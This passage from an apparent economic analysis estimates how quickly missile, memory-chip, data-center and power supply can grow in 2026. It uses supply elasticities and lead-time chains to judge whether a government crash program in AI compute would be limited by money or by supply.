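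Higher production would greatly shorten the time needed to restock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that the US had 452 THAAD missiles before the war and may have fired as much as 48 percent of them, while CNN's sources said nearly 80 percent. Those shares imply that 217 to 362 missiles need replacing. That would take two to four years at 96 a year, but only six to eleven months at 400 a year, if every missile went to American stocks. Since the higher rate is years away, CSIS expects restocking to take at least three years.

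Limited funding was part of the reason for the slow growth. The Pentagon used to buy munitions one year at a time, which gave companies little reason to expand capacity. In the summer of 2026 it signed seven-year contracts with Lockheed Martin, worth $35.3 billion for THAAD and $58.6 billion for PAC-3. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said in an interview reproduced by NDTV Profit that such contracts had led firms to invest their own money. Lockheed plans to invest more than $8 billion by 2030. But Duffey said Congress still had to provide the funding. Until it does, the companies bear more of the risk than tool builders did under the pool orders of 1951.

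France was slow to place orders too. It ordered its latest expansion of shell production in November 2026, more than four years after the invasion, so its output in those years doesn't show how fast French industry could have grown.

Other delays come from suppliers. Les Forges de Tarbes, the only French company that can make the hollow bodies of these shells, went into receivership in October 2026, and the government is talking to four possible buyers. Without shell bodies, the explosives and machining lines that France has just ordered will be useless. Solid rocket motors are the tightest constraint on American missile production. The Pentagon has brought in a second supplier of PAC-3 motors, and Boeing has a $14.7 billion order to triple production of the part that guides the missile to its target.

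US shell production shows how hard it is to learn to run a plant. *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Peck, 2026) reports a government watchdog's finding that manufacturing problems are disrupting the Army's plans for more shells. Meanwhile, the Army is paying $635 million for another 155 mm complex in Iowa, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN*. That plant will load explosives into shells, so it needs a steady supply of metal bodies. There is also a gap in planning, as there was in 1951. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) cites a GAO finding that no overall plan links munitions output and funding to what the forces need.

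Some ramps have gone well. Lockheed Martin's *More Rockets, Faster* reports output of nearly 14,000 GMLRS rockets a year, ahead of schedule. The company has an interest in reporting success, but a production rate is fairly easy to check. GMLRS already has two American sources of motors, and Lockheed expects a third to qualify in 2027.

### Estimating how long a ramp will take

1. State the output wanted per month and the date.
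2. List every step between signing the contract and reaching that output. Include the steps at suppliers, and at the suppliers' own suppliers.
3. Give each step a time from a recent comparable project, and mark which steps can overlap.
4. Add up each chain of steps that must follow one another. The longest chain sets the date, as the lunar module did for Apollo.
5. For each step on that chain, find out whether money has shortened it before, and by how much.
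6. Recalculate after every change, because a different chain may now be the longest.

| Step | Time in past cases | What has shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Eight months for the Fisher lathes | Early agreement on prices and priorities |
| Construction | 15 months at Unterlüß | Probably money and a firm customer |
| Equipment | One to three years in 1952 | Early orders, idle tools, subcontracting |
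| Training | Efficiency down by more than a third at Warner & Swasey after six months of hiring | Work sent to firms that already have skilled staff |
| Reaching full output | More than a year at Unterlüß | Steady orders and standard designs |

A priority rating shortens the wait for equipment too, but only by making another buyer wait longer.

Suppose a government wants to triple output of a missile. The factory needs a new building and new tools, and the motor supplier must open another production line.

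| Chain | Steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Contract 3, delivery 24, installation 3, trial production 6, climb to full output 12 | 48 |
| Building | Contract 3, construction 15, installation 3, trial production 6, climb to full output 12 | 39 |
| Motors | Contract 3, new line and testing 27, climb to full output 12 | 42 |

Paying builders to finish five months early would not speed up the program, because the tools would still arrive later. Finding idle tools could cut their delivery from 24 months to 12 and shorten the chain of steps that depends on them to 36 months. Motors would then hold up the missile, so the program would save six months instead of twelve. Spending on the motor line could save another three months, after which the building would be the limit.

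These totals assume that every step goes to plan, which is optimistic. In the summer of 1950 the armed forces asked Pratt & Whitney to double engine output in 9 months and triple it in 15. The company took 15 months to double it, 67 percent longer than planned, and expected to take 24 months to triple it, 60 percent longer. With similar delays, the 42-month missile plan would take 67 to 70 months.

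## How fast the supply of AI chips, memory and power can grow

Like the missile factory, an AI data center depends on several supply chains, some of them longer than the factory's. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print processors onto silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. The finished servers go into a building that needs cooling, transformers, and either a grid connection or its own power plant. A shortage at any point limits the total supply of compute, or processing capacity for AI.

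The clearest shortage in 2026 is in memory, and it is severe enough to show roughly how little extra output a surge in spending can buy.

### Memory prices and output

Data centers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. HBM is a fast, stacked form of DRAM.

The flash figures are easier to interpret, because they compare the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. According to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, published by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, revenue rose about 400 percent over the year, while the number of bits shipped rose 14 percent. The one-market model turns these into a price and an elasticity:

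- Spending rose by a factor of 5 and quantity by a factor of 1.14, so the average price rose by a factor of 5 / 1.14 = 4.4.
- Since *Q* = *P*^*e*, the supply elasticity is ln *Q* / ln *P* = 0.131 / 1.48, or about 0.09.

Buyers now spent $500 on flash for every $100 they had spent in 2025. At 2025 prices, the new quantity would have cost $114, so only $14 of the extra $400, or 3.5 percent, bought more memory. In the scramble for raw materials in 1951, 27 percent of American importers' extra spending bought more materials.

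The DRAM figures are harder to use. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's estimate that revenue rose 369 percent over the year, to just under $200 billion in the quarter, with shipments up about 4 percent. If the 4 percent also covers the year, prices rose by a factor of 4.5 (4.69 / 1.04) and the elasticity is about 0.03. But the 4 percent is probably growth since the previous quarter. ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) describes it that way, and TechRadar says shipments grew 4 percent "in the quarter."

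The full-year rise was then probably larger. One rough estimate assumes 4 percent growth in each of four quarters, and another uses Counterpoint's forecast, reported by SemiMedia, that world DRAM output would grow about 24 percent in 2026.

| Memory | Growth in bits over a year | Rise in price | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, if the 4 percent covers a year | 4% | 4.5 times | 0.03 |
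| Flash | 14% | 4.4 times | 0.09 |
| DRAM, if shipments grew 4 percent every quarter | 17% | 4.0 times | 0.11 |
| DRAM, using the output forecast for 2026 | 24% | 3.8 times | 0.16 |

We would need the average price a year earlier to know how much shipments grew. Counterpoint puts the price in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit. Shipments grew 4 percent if the price a year earlier was 42 cents, and 24 percent if it was 50 cents. The rise in revenue is more certain, because a second firm's figures agree with it. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gives $41.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives more than $192 billion a year later, about 4.6 times as much.

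Even the highest of these elasticities is below the 0.25 that suited a shipyard with two docks, and is about a tenth of what Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar found for manufacturing near full capacity. One more dollar of spending brings about 14 cents' worth of extra memory at the going price if the elasticity is 0.16, and 3 cents' worth if it is 0.03.

Part of the rise in the average price could come from buyers switching to more expensive kinds of memory. If a firm sells 90 chips at $1 and 10 at $5, and later sells 80 and 20, its average price rises from $1.40 to $1.80 although neither price has changed. If buyers did switch, the true price rise would be smaller, and the elasticity higher, than in the table. HBM is the obvious kind for them to have switched to, but Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports that its share of DRAM revenue fell.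 HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in computers and servers, rose 500 percent. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* also found that HBM was selling at close to the price of ordinary DRAM.

A shift from phone memory to large server modules may still have raised the average. Such a shift doesn't affect the price of a single unchanged product. TechRadar, citing *Fortune*, reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 on contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. That is 5.5 times as much, a larger increase than in the average.

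Memory makers regularly raise output by moving to finer manufacturing processes, so they would have made some of the extra bits even at the old prices. The supply response to the change in price may have been close to zero.

### Why the price rises slowed

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). TrendForce expects a rise of only 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter. It attributes the slowdown to long-term contracts, which cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and to PC and phone makers nearing the most they can pay, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The slowdown therefore may not mean that the shortage is easing.

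Such caps hide scarcity, as the legal ceiling on steel prices did in 1951. A buyer without a long-term contract probably pays well above the average price, if it can find memory at all. A price index therefore understates the price a new customer would face in late 2026.

Stockpiling may also have inflated demand. Counterpoint Research's *Tight Supply, Rising Prices* (2026) raised its forecast of third-quarter price rises from 5–10 percent to 10–20 percent because customers kept bringing their orders forward. Their purchases could fall once they have stocked up, as those of American households did in 1951. But data centers use the chips immediately, so stockpiles are probably small compared with the shortage.

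### Why output responded so little

Memory plants were already busy. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* puts the industry's capacity utilization at about 95 percent in a strong boom and as low as 50 percent in a deep slump. A plant running at 95 percent can raise its output by only about 5 percent before it is full.

A memory maker can get more bits from each wafer with a finer process, or it can build new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. TrendForce expected makers to rely mainly on finer processes in 2026, because new cleanrooms take too long to build. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that makers are also switching to a new generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits supply in the meantime.

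The slumps also give memory makers the same reason to fear idle plants that American tool builders had in 1950. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM, so few others can fill the gap if these three are cautious about expanding.

Chinese memory makers have grown faster, but they are still too small to change total supply much. Yangtze Memory shipped about 50 percent more bits of flash than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, and CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 percent.

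### Who goes without

Total output is nearly fixed, so AI companies' purchases leave less for other buyers. AI data centers will use roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM this year, according to projections reported by Engadget. Shipments of phones and PCs have fallen about 20 percent.

HBM will probably keep displacing ordinary DRAM, because the two compete for the same wafers. A Samsung executive said in September that HBM could take nearly 30 percent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent in 2026. The share left for other DRAM would then fall from 80 to about 70 percent, so total output would have to grow about 14 percent (80 / 70 = 1.14) just to keep the supply of other DRAM constant. With that growth, the supply of HBM would rise about 71 percent. AI companies can therefore receive far more memory even if total output grows only a little.

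A government supplier has already lost out this way. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes communications equipment for the military, ordered servers last winter for a defense contract. In Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, W5 says its supplier told it in late May that the servers were on their way, then sent them to a "more important order." W5 found replacements at three smaller manufacturers for only $2,000 extra and met its deadline. A priority rating should have put W5's order ahead of commercial ones, so either the order had no rating or the supplier ignored it.

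Even the richest buyers can't always secure supply by offering more money. Fund manager Carl Kawaja says Elon Musk told him about offering Samsung a long-term purchase commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories. Both times, Samsung's chairman reportedly replied that everyone else was offering the same. The story is second-hand and Samsung declined to comment, but it describes a seller that could not make use of more money.

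### Output sold years in advance

Memory buyers used to rely on informal agreements. Many now sign binding contracts for up to five years and pay 25 to 30 percent in advance, and some share the cost of a new factory. These payments serve the same purpose as the government's pool orders of 1951, but the private buyer takes the risk that nobody will want the product.

| Maker | Already sold | Reported by |
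|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029 | Hindustan Times |
| SK Hynix | At least half of its flash capacity for 2027 and 2028 | UA.News |
| Samsung | Almost 80% of its 2027 memory output | Engadget |
| Micron | 75% of its 2027 HBM output | Engadget |
| Micron | At least $150 billion of memory under multi-year contracts | Hindustan Times |
| Kioxia | All its flash for 2027 and more than half for 2028 | UA.News |
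| SanDisk | About two-thirds of its flash for fiscal 2028 | UA.News |

Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors that it would continue through 2030. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that the industry needs at least four to five years to build enough wafer capacity and will produce about 20 percent less than customers want until at least 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Counterpoint forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year, and the main new factories open only in 2028.

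Sellers benefit when customers believe a shortage will last, so these forecasts deserve some suspicion. The advance payments are stronger evidence, because customers are spending their own cash based on what they expect. Contracts can still fail. Framework, a small computer maker, says memory suppliers backed out of agreements with it when prices rose, and buyers might try the same if prices fell.

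Some people in the industry expect a glut. Jason Chen, the chief executive of the computer maker Acer, thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheaper Chinese memory arrives. In October 2026 memory shares dropped after a South Korean publication quoted experts who predicted a flood of new supply in 2029. Gray describes an earlier scare in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*. In June 2026 SK, Samsung and the internet company Naver announced $880 billion of chip plants and data centers, more than half of South Korea's annual output. By mid-July SK Hynix's shares had fallen 38 percent and Samsung's 29 percent. A long slump in its share price could lead a company to postpone a factory, so 2028 capacity is less certain than the 2027 shortage.

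### The rest of the chain

Processors, buildings and power plants have their own lead times. The 2025 estimates for them below come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI.

| Input | Recent output and plans | Time needed to add more | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | More than $192 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026; capacity to grow 50% by 2028 | New factories from 2028 | Evertiq, Hindustan Times |
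| HBM | 20% of DRAM production in 2026, perhaps nearly 30% in 2027 | Depends on the same wafers as other DRAM | Engadget |
| Flash | Bits shipped up 14% in a year | Most new capacity in 2029 or later | Choi, UA.News |
| Advanced processors | 1–2 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the time, in 2024 | About 2 years to re-equip a fab, 4–5 years to plan and build one | Epoch AI |
| Lithography machines | Mostly from ASML | 12–18 months from order to delivery | Epoch AI |
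| Very large data centers | About 300 MW at the largest AI cluster in 2025; sites of 1.2 GW and more than 1.5 GW planned | 1–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Large power plants | 100–1,000 MW each in the United States | 2–3 years, though past plants took 2–6 | Epoch AI |

These processor and power estimates predate the shortages of 2026, so current waits may be longer. They are also typical times, which a determined firm can sometimes beat. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Meta's Hyperion site, by contrast, was due four to five years after it was planned.

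Advanced packaging can also delay a program. A packaging plant that is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) finishes fewer processors, however many wafers the fab delivers. A site may also have to wait for gas turbines, which a few large companies make, or for high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order. These parts are a small share of a data center's cost, so an AI company can afford to pay far more than usual for them. Paying more will move the company up the queue, but it doesn't add production capacity.

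The method used for missiles gives a rough date for when new orders could increase the world's total supply of compute. Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to order well beyond existing plans. Re-equipping a fab would take until about the end of 2028, and building a power plant would take until 2029. Extra memory would have to come from factories that open in 2028 or later, and SK Hynix has already sold its output through 2029. So most of the compute that a large new buyer could add before about 2029 would probably otherwise have gone to other buyers.

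### Why larger orders take longer

Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of compute even if investors stay willing to pay, because larger orders depend on things that take longer to build. A lab can rent less than $30 million of processors almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. At around $3 billion it needs a new data center, and at $10–30 billion it needs a very large one with its own power plant. At $30 billion chipmakers have to re-equip fabs, and at $300 billion they have to build new ones. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

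The argument also depends on investors funding growth in steps. Each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the one before, so investors want to see whether the last one paid off before they fund the next. These delays add up. In an invented example, a lab that makes three tenfold increases, each taking a year, has a thousand times the compute after three years. If the increases instead take one, two and three years, reaching that level takes six years.

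Epoch estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would pass $1 trillion around 2030. The longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch says the added delay might be half as large as it assumes, and that massive early spending, such as an "AI Manhattan Project," might shorten the lead times. Companies can start applying for permits before they have the money. A lab can also keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of the compute it already has.

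The memory contracts of 2026 are evidence against the assumption that investors wait for results, since buyers have paid deposits on chips they will receive years later. But the contracts support the claim about lead times, because buyers would be unlikely to commit so far ahead if they could get the chips sooner. The projection also leaves out the effect of higher memory prices. Epoch counts compute in dollars adjusted for general inflation, and a dollar buys less compute when memory costs four times as much.

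### Is money still buying more compute?

Much of the extra money seems to go into higher prices. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that the cost of high-memory servers tripled. Financial firms building data centers paid anyway.

Rents for AI processors have risen too. An existing chip normally rents for less each year as better ones appear, so rents can rise only if customers want compute sooner than factories can deliver new chips.

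However, the big cloud companies are still raising their capital expenditure (capex), and the world's stock of AI compute is still growing fast. Capex is the weaker evidence because it would rise even if companies only paid more for the same equipment, whereas growth in installed compute reflects real output. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, and GamesBeat reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so the number of HBM chips reaching AI companies probably grew a great deal.

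These facts are compatible because they describe different buyers. An AI company with enough cash is still partly limited by money, since spending more can win it memory that would have gone into phones. The memory industry as a whole is close to the limit of what it can supply. A forecast of AI compute based on growth in total memory output would be too low for the next year or two, then become more accurate as the memory left to take from phones and PCs runs out. AI data centers already use about 70 percent of DRAM, so taking all the rest would increase their supply by less than half.

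### Requests for power that nobody will use

Some of the apparent demand for data centers isn't real. In Britain, the queue of large users waiting for a grid connection grew from 41 GW to 125 GW, more than twice the country's peak electricity demand.

A developer who wants one data center has good reason to apply in several places, because it doesn't know which network will connect it first, and an application costs very little compared with the building. If developers went from one application per project to three, a 41 GW queue would grow to 123 GW with no new projects. Nobody knows how much of the real increase came from this, and some of it surely came from new projects. As the queue gets longer, developers also apply earlier and in more places, which lengthens it further, much as manufacturers overstated their needs for metal in 1942.

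Suppose developers file three grid applications for each data center they plan, and a third of them never find the money to build. A 125 GW queue would then contain about 28 GW of real demand (125 / 3 × 2/3). A network operator that built for the full queue would waste most of the equipment, but it couldn't ignore the queue without leaving real projects waiting. Announced capacity can also overstate demand, because a company can announce a site before it has the chips, customers or financing. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment.

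Deposits help separate real orders from speculative ones. A memory buyer that has paid 30 percent in advance is unlikely to place the same order with three suppliers. The memory makers' prepaid order books are therefore better evidence of demand than the grid queue, and the grid queue is better evidence than press releases. A grid operator could get better information by charging a large deposit that it returns when the data center opens.

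### Is power or silicon the tighter limit?

Pilz and colleagues (2025) expected power to be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing. An earlier Epoch AI study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030 also found that power was the tightest limit, ahead of chips and data. Their reasoning is based on the size of the sites. Colossus already needed about 300 MW, and a cluster ten times larger would need the output of several big power plants in one place. Transmission lines are slow to build, and every new connection needs approval.

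Others argue that chips are the tighter limit, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and AI companies can outbid almost any other user for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor and its share of the server cost $40,000, draw 1.5 kW including cooling, and run on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A year's electricity costs about $1,300, so even if the price of power doubled, the increase would be small compared with the price of the equipment. A company short of power can also split its computing between several sites, generate electricity next to the data center, or pay to reopen an old plant, but it has no comparable way around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

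Cheap power doesn't help a site that can't get a connection, and money is less effective against local opposition than against high prices. Residents object to the noise, the water use, the new power lines and the risk of higher electricity bills, and officials who answer to them can refuse a permit no matter how much a company is willing to spend. Texas paused approvals in August 2026. A pause like that delays any project that depends on the site, even if the company already has its chips.

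The two sides could test their claims by checking what is idle. If power is the limit, processors should be piling up in warehouses, and prices for memory and servers should be falling. If chips are the limit, there should be finished buildings with electricity but no chips to install. In late 2026, prices suggest that the limit is chips, and memory in particular, since buyers are accepting large price increases on contracts they have already signed. But these prices are national or worldwide averages, and one company may lack chips while another has chips on order and is waiting for a substation.

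New memory factories are due to open from 2028, and large power plants ordered now would open at about the same time or later. If the factories open on schedule but the power plants are late, electricity could become the tighter limit toward the end of the decade, as Pilz and colleagues expected.

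## Would money or supply limit a government crash program in AI?

The United States government's AI research program is so small that its size depends on what Congress and the agencies will fund, not on supply. AI companies spent enough in 2026 to run into a severe shortage of memory chips, and the government would meet the same shortage if it spent the share of GDP that NASA took at the peak of Apollo. Most of what it bought in the first year or two would then come out of other buyers' orders.

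### What the government spends now

The main federal program is the Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to scientific research that the Department of Energy has overseen since November 2025. In July 2026 the administration extended it to more than 15 agencies and committed $5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so a large part of the $5 billion probably comes from other research.

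*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, which works out to about $18 million a project. Applications overstate demand, because applying costs little compared with the grant. But even if only one rejected proposal in ten deserved funding, the program could have supported more than twice as many projects with more money, so money is the limit at this scale.

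In October the White House announced another package worth more than $6 billion, but that total combines money from government, companies, universities and philanthropies. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* lists items such as $1.8 billion for virtual models of cells and $215 million for a quantum computing competition. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing resources. The largest pledge, Nvidia's $1 billion, covers five years (Lilly 2026, *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*). The Energy Department's own new AI awards that day totaled $159 million for 12 projects.

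President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force that month, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts and deal with companies and the public, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, and it is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). In early December AI companies and officials were discussing outside audits and an independent oversight committee, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports, but neither these measures nor the force is a purchasing program.

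The nearest thing to a government crash program in AI is the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the fiscal 2027 defense request, which Congress has yet to approve. Private spending is much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about $2.3 billion a day, the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would cover roughly two days of their spending.

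### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much compute a much larger American program could assemble (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' compute, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

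1. Set the budget. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo. In 2025 those shares were worth about $122 billion and $244 billion. The larger figure counts everything NASA did, so it overstates the cost of the Moon program alone.
2. Turn money into chips. Berg and Ho assume $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. An H100 delivers 22 billion operations a second per dollar, and they expect that figure to improve by 30 percent a year. The purchases add up to about 17 million H100-equivalents.
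3. Turn chips into a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles the rate. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations).
4. Check the answer against Nvidia's sales. The United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, and the sales trend would add about $230 billion a year. If one project controlled nearly all of this, it would have 27 million H100-equivalents. On the assumptions in step 3, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.
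5. Estimate the electricity. Berg and Ho expect 27 million H100-equivalents to need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average use.

Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4. They think pooling existing compute would by itself bring progress forward by about a year.

The arithmetic in step 3 is easy to reproduce:

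0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The power figure works out at 274 watts per H100-equivalent, which looks too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centers with 1.9 GW of capacity, or about 1,100 watts each. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assume, that falls to about 570 watts by the end of 2027, and 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 GW. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts 550 watts for 2027, which gives almost the same total. The difference seems to come from Berg and Ho's assumption that chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed draw only 40 percent of their power, when chips still use a good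 deal of electricity while waiting for data.

This weakens their conclusion that power would not limit the project. They pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants due in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but not 15 GW. They also suggested expanding the sites planned at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from nearby plants. Expanding either site to 7.4 GW would use 2 to 6 percent of the state's generating capacity, and expanding it to 15 GW would use much more.

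Berg and Ho also assumed three years of purchases, but a project that started in 2027 would have only one year before their deadline. Even with the better chips they expected by then, $244 billion would buy about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Private spending on AI has also grown. Epoch AI expects total AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP and nearly four times the share that Apollo took. The Manhattan Project was small enough to get priority for supplies without displacing much other work, but an extra $244 billion for AI would make up about a fifth of the new total.

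### What a $244 billion order would buy

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of such a program on prices. The one-market model can give a rough estimate of that effect. If private companies spend a fixed $1,000 billion a year on AI equipment and the government adds $244 billion, total spending rises by 24.4%.

With a supply elasticity of 0.1, prices rise by a factor of 1.244^(1/1.1) = 1.22. The government receives goods worth $200 billion at the old prices (244 / 1.22), while private companies receive $820 billion worth, $180 billion less than before. So only about $20 billion of the government's goods are new output. With an elasticity of 1, prices rise 12 percent and much more of the money goes to extra equipment.

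| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Government receives, at old prices ($bn) | Taken from private buyers ($bn) | New output ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 1 | 12% | 219 | 103 | 115 |

The government gets at least 80 percent of what it hoped for in both cases, so they look much alike from inside the program. They differ almost entirely in their effect on other buyers. With an elasticity of 0.1, a program manager could report success while the country's total stock of AI equipment barely grew.

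An elasticity of 0.1 is probably closer to the truth for a large, unexpected order due within a year, while 1 is plausible for an order spread over three or four years, with new memory factories opening. Memory output in 2026 responded with an elasticity between 0.03 and 0.16. AI buyers face a higher elasticity than this because AI companies can still take some memory from phone and PC makers, and because AI equipment also includes buildings, cooling and generators, whose supply can expand more easily.

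Supply already appears to limit some private spending. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. A government order would compete for the same delayed capacity.

The calculation depends on several assumptions.

- Everyone pays the same price. In practice, buyers have already reserved much of the memory output of 2027 under long-term contracts. Suppose private companies hold fixed-price contracts for three-quarters of all AI equipment. The government then competes only for the rest. With an elasticity of 0.1, the open-market price rises about 64 percent, and $244 billion buys only about $149 billion worth at old prices. To do better, the government would have to override the contracts with priority ratings.
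- Private budgets stay fixed. If companies instead raised their spending until they could buy as much as before, the government's $200 billion of goods would have to be entirely new output. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 20 percent rise in output needs prices about six times as high (1.2^10 = 6.2). No private budget would stretch that far, so companies would lose some of their supply however hard they resisted.
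- The government buys the same mix of goods as everyone else. A program that spent more on memory and less on buildings would push prices up further.
- The starting budget is $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies alone could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). With a larger private market, the same $244 billion moves prices less, but nearly the same share of the goods comes from other buyers.

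Chip prices add even more uncertainty than the elasticity does. Berg and Ho's assumptions imply that $244 billion would buy about 7 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or 6 million after a 22 percent price rise. Dean forecasts a cost of $15,000 per H100-equivalent that year. At that price, the same money would buy 16 million, or 13 million after the price rise. The memory shortage makes his cost forecast look optimistic.

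### Three ways to get the compute

A government could order new equipment, take over compute that already exists, or pay for factories.

To order new equipment, the government would need an appropriation and probably priority orders under the Defense Production Act, since so much output is already sold. A priority order can make Nvidia deliver to the government first, but it doesn't make a foreign factory produce more. With the money and priority orders in place, chips could arrive within months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI processors, cut the time it needs to install new hardware from about three months to weeks during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Finding buildings with enough electricity would take longer, unless the government also took over sites from the companies whose orders it had displaced.

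Taking over existing compute would be faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps 2 million |
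| Meta's AI lab | perhaps 1 million |

The last two figures are rough because they assume that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips. Together the five labs had about 6 million, three to four times as many as any one of them. A 100-day run on all of them would reach roughly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about the same as a year of buying at Berg and Ho's prices. The total has probably at least tripled since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry.

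The other half of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, smaller labs' models and cloud services, and some of it is outside the United States. To get more than the five labs' share, a government would have to interrupt many ordinary businesses.

The pooled compute would be difficult to use for a single training run because it is spread over many sites and uses several kinds of chip, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. It could still run experiments and serve finished models.

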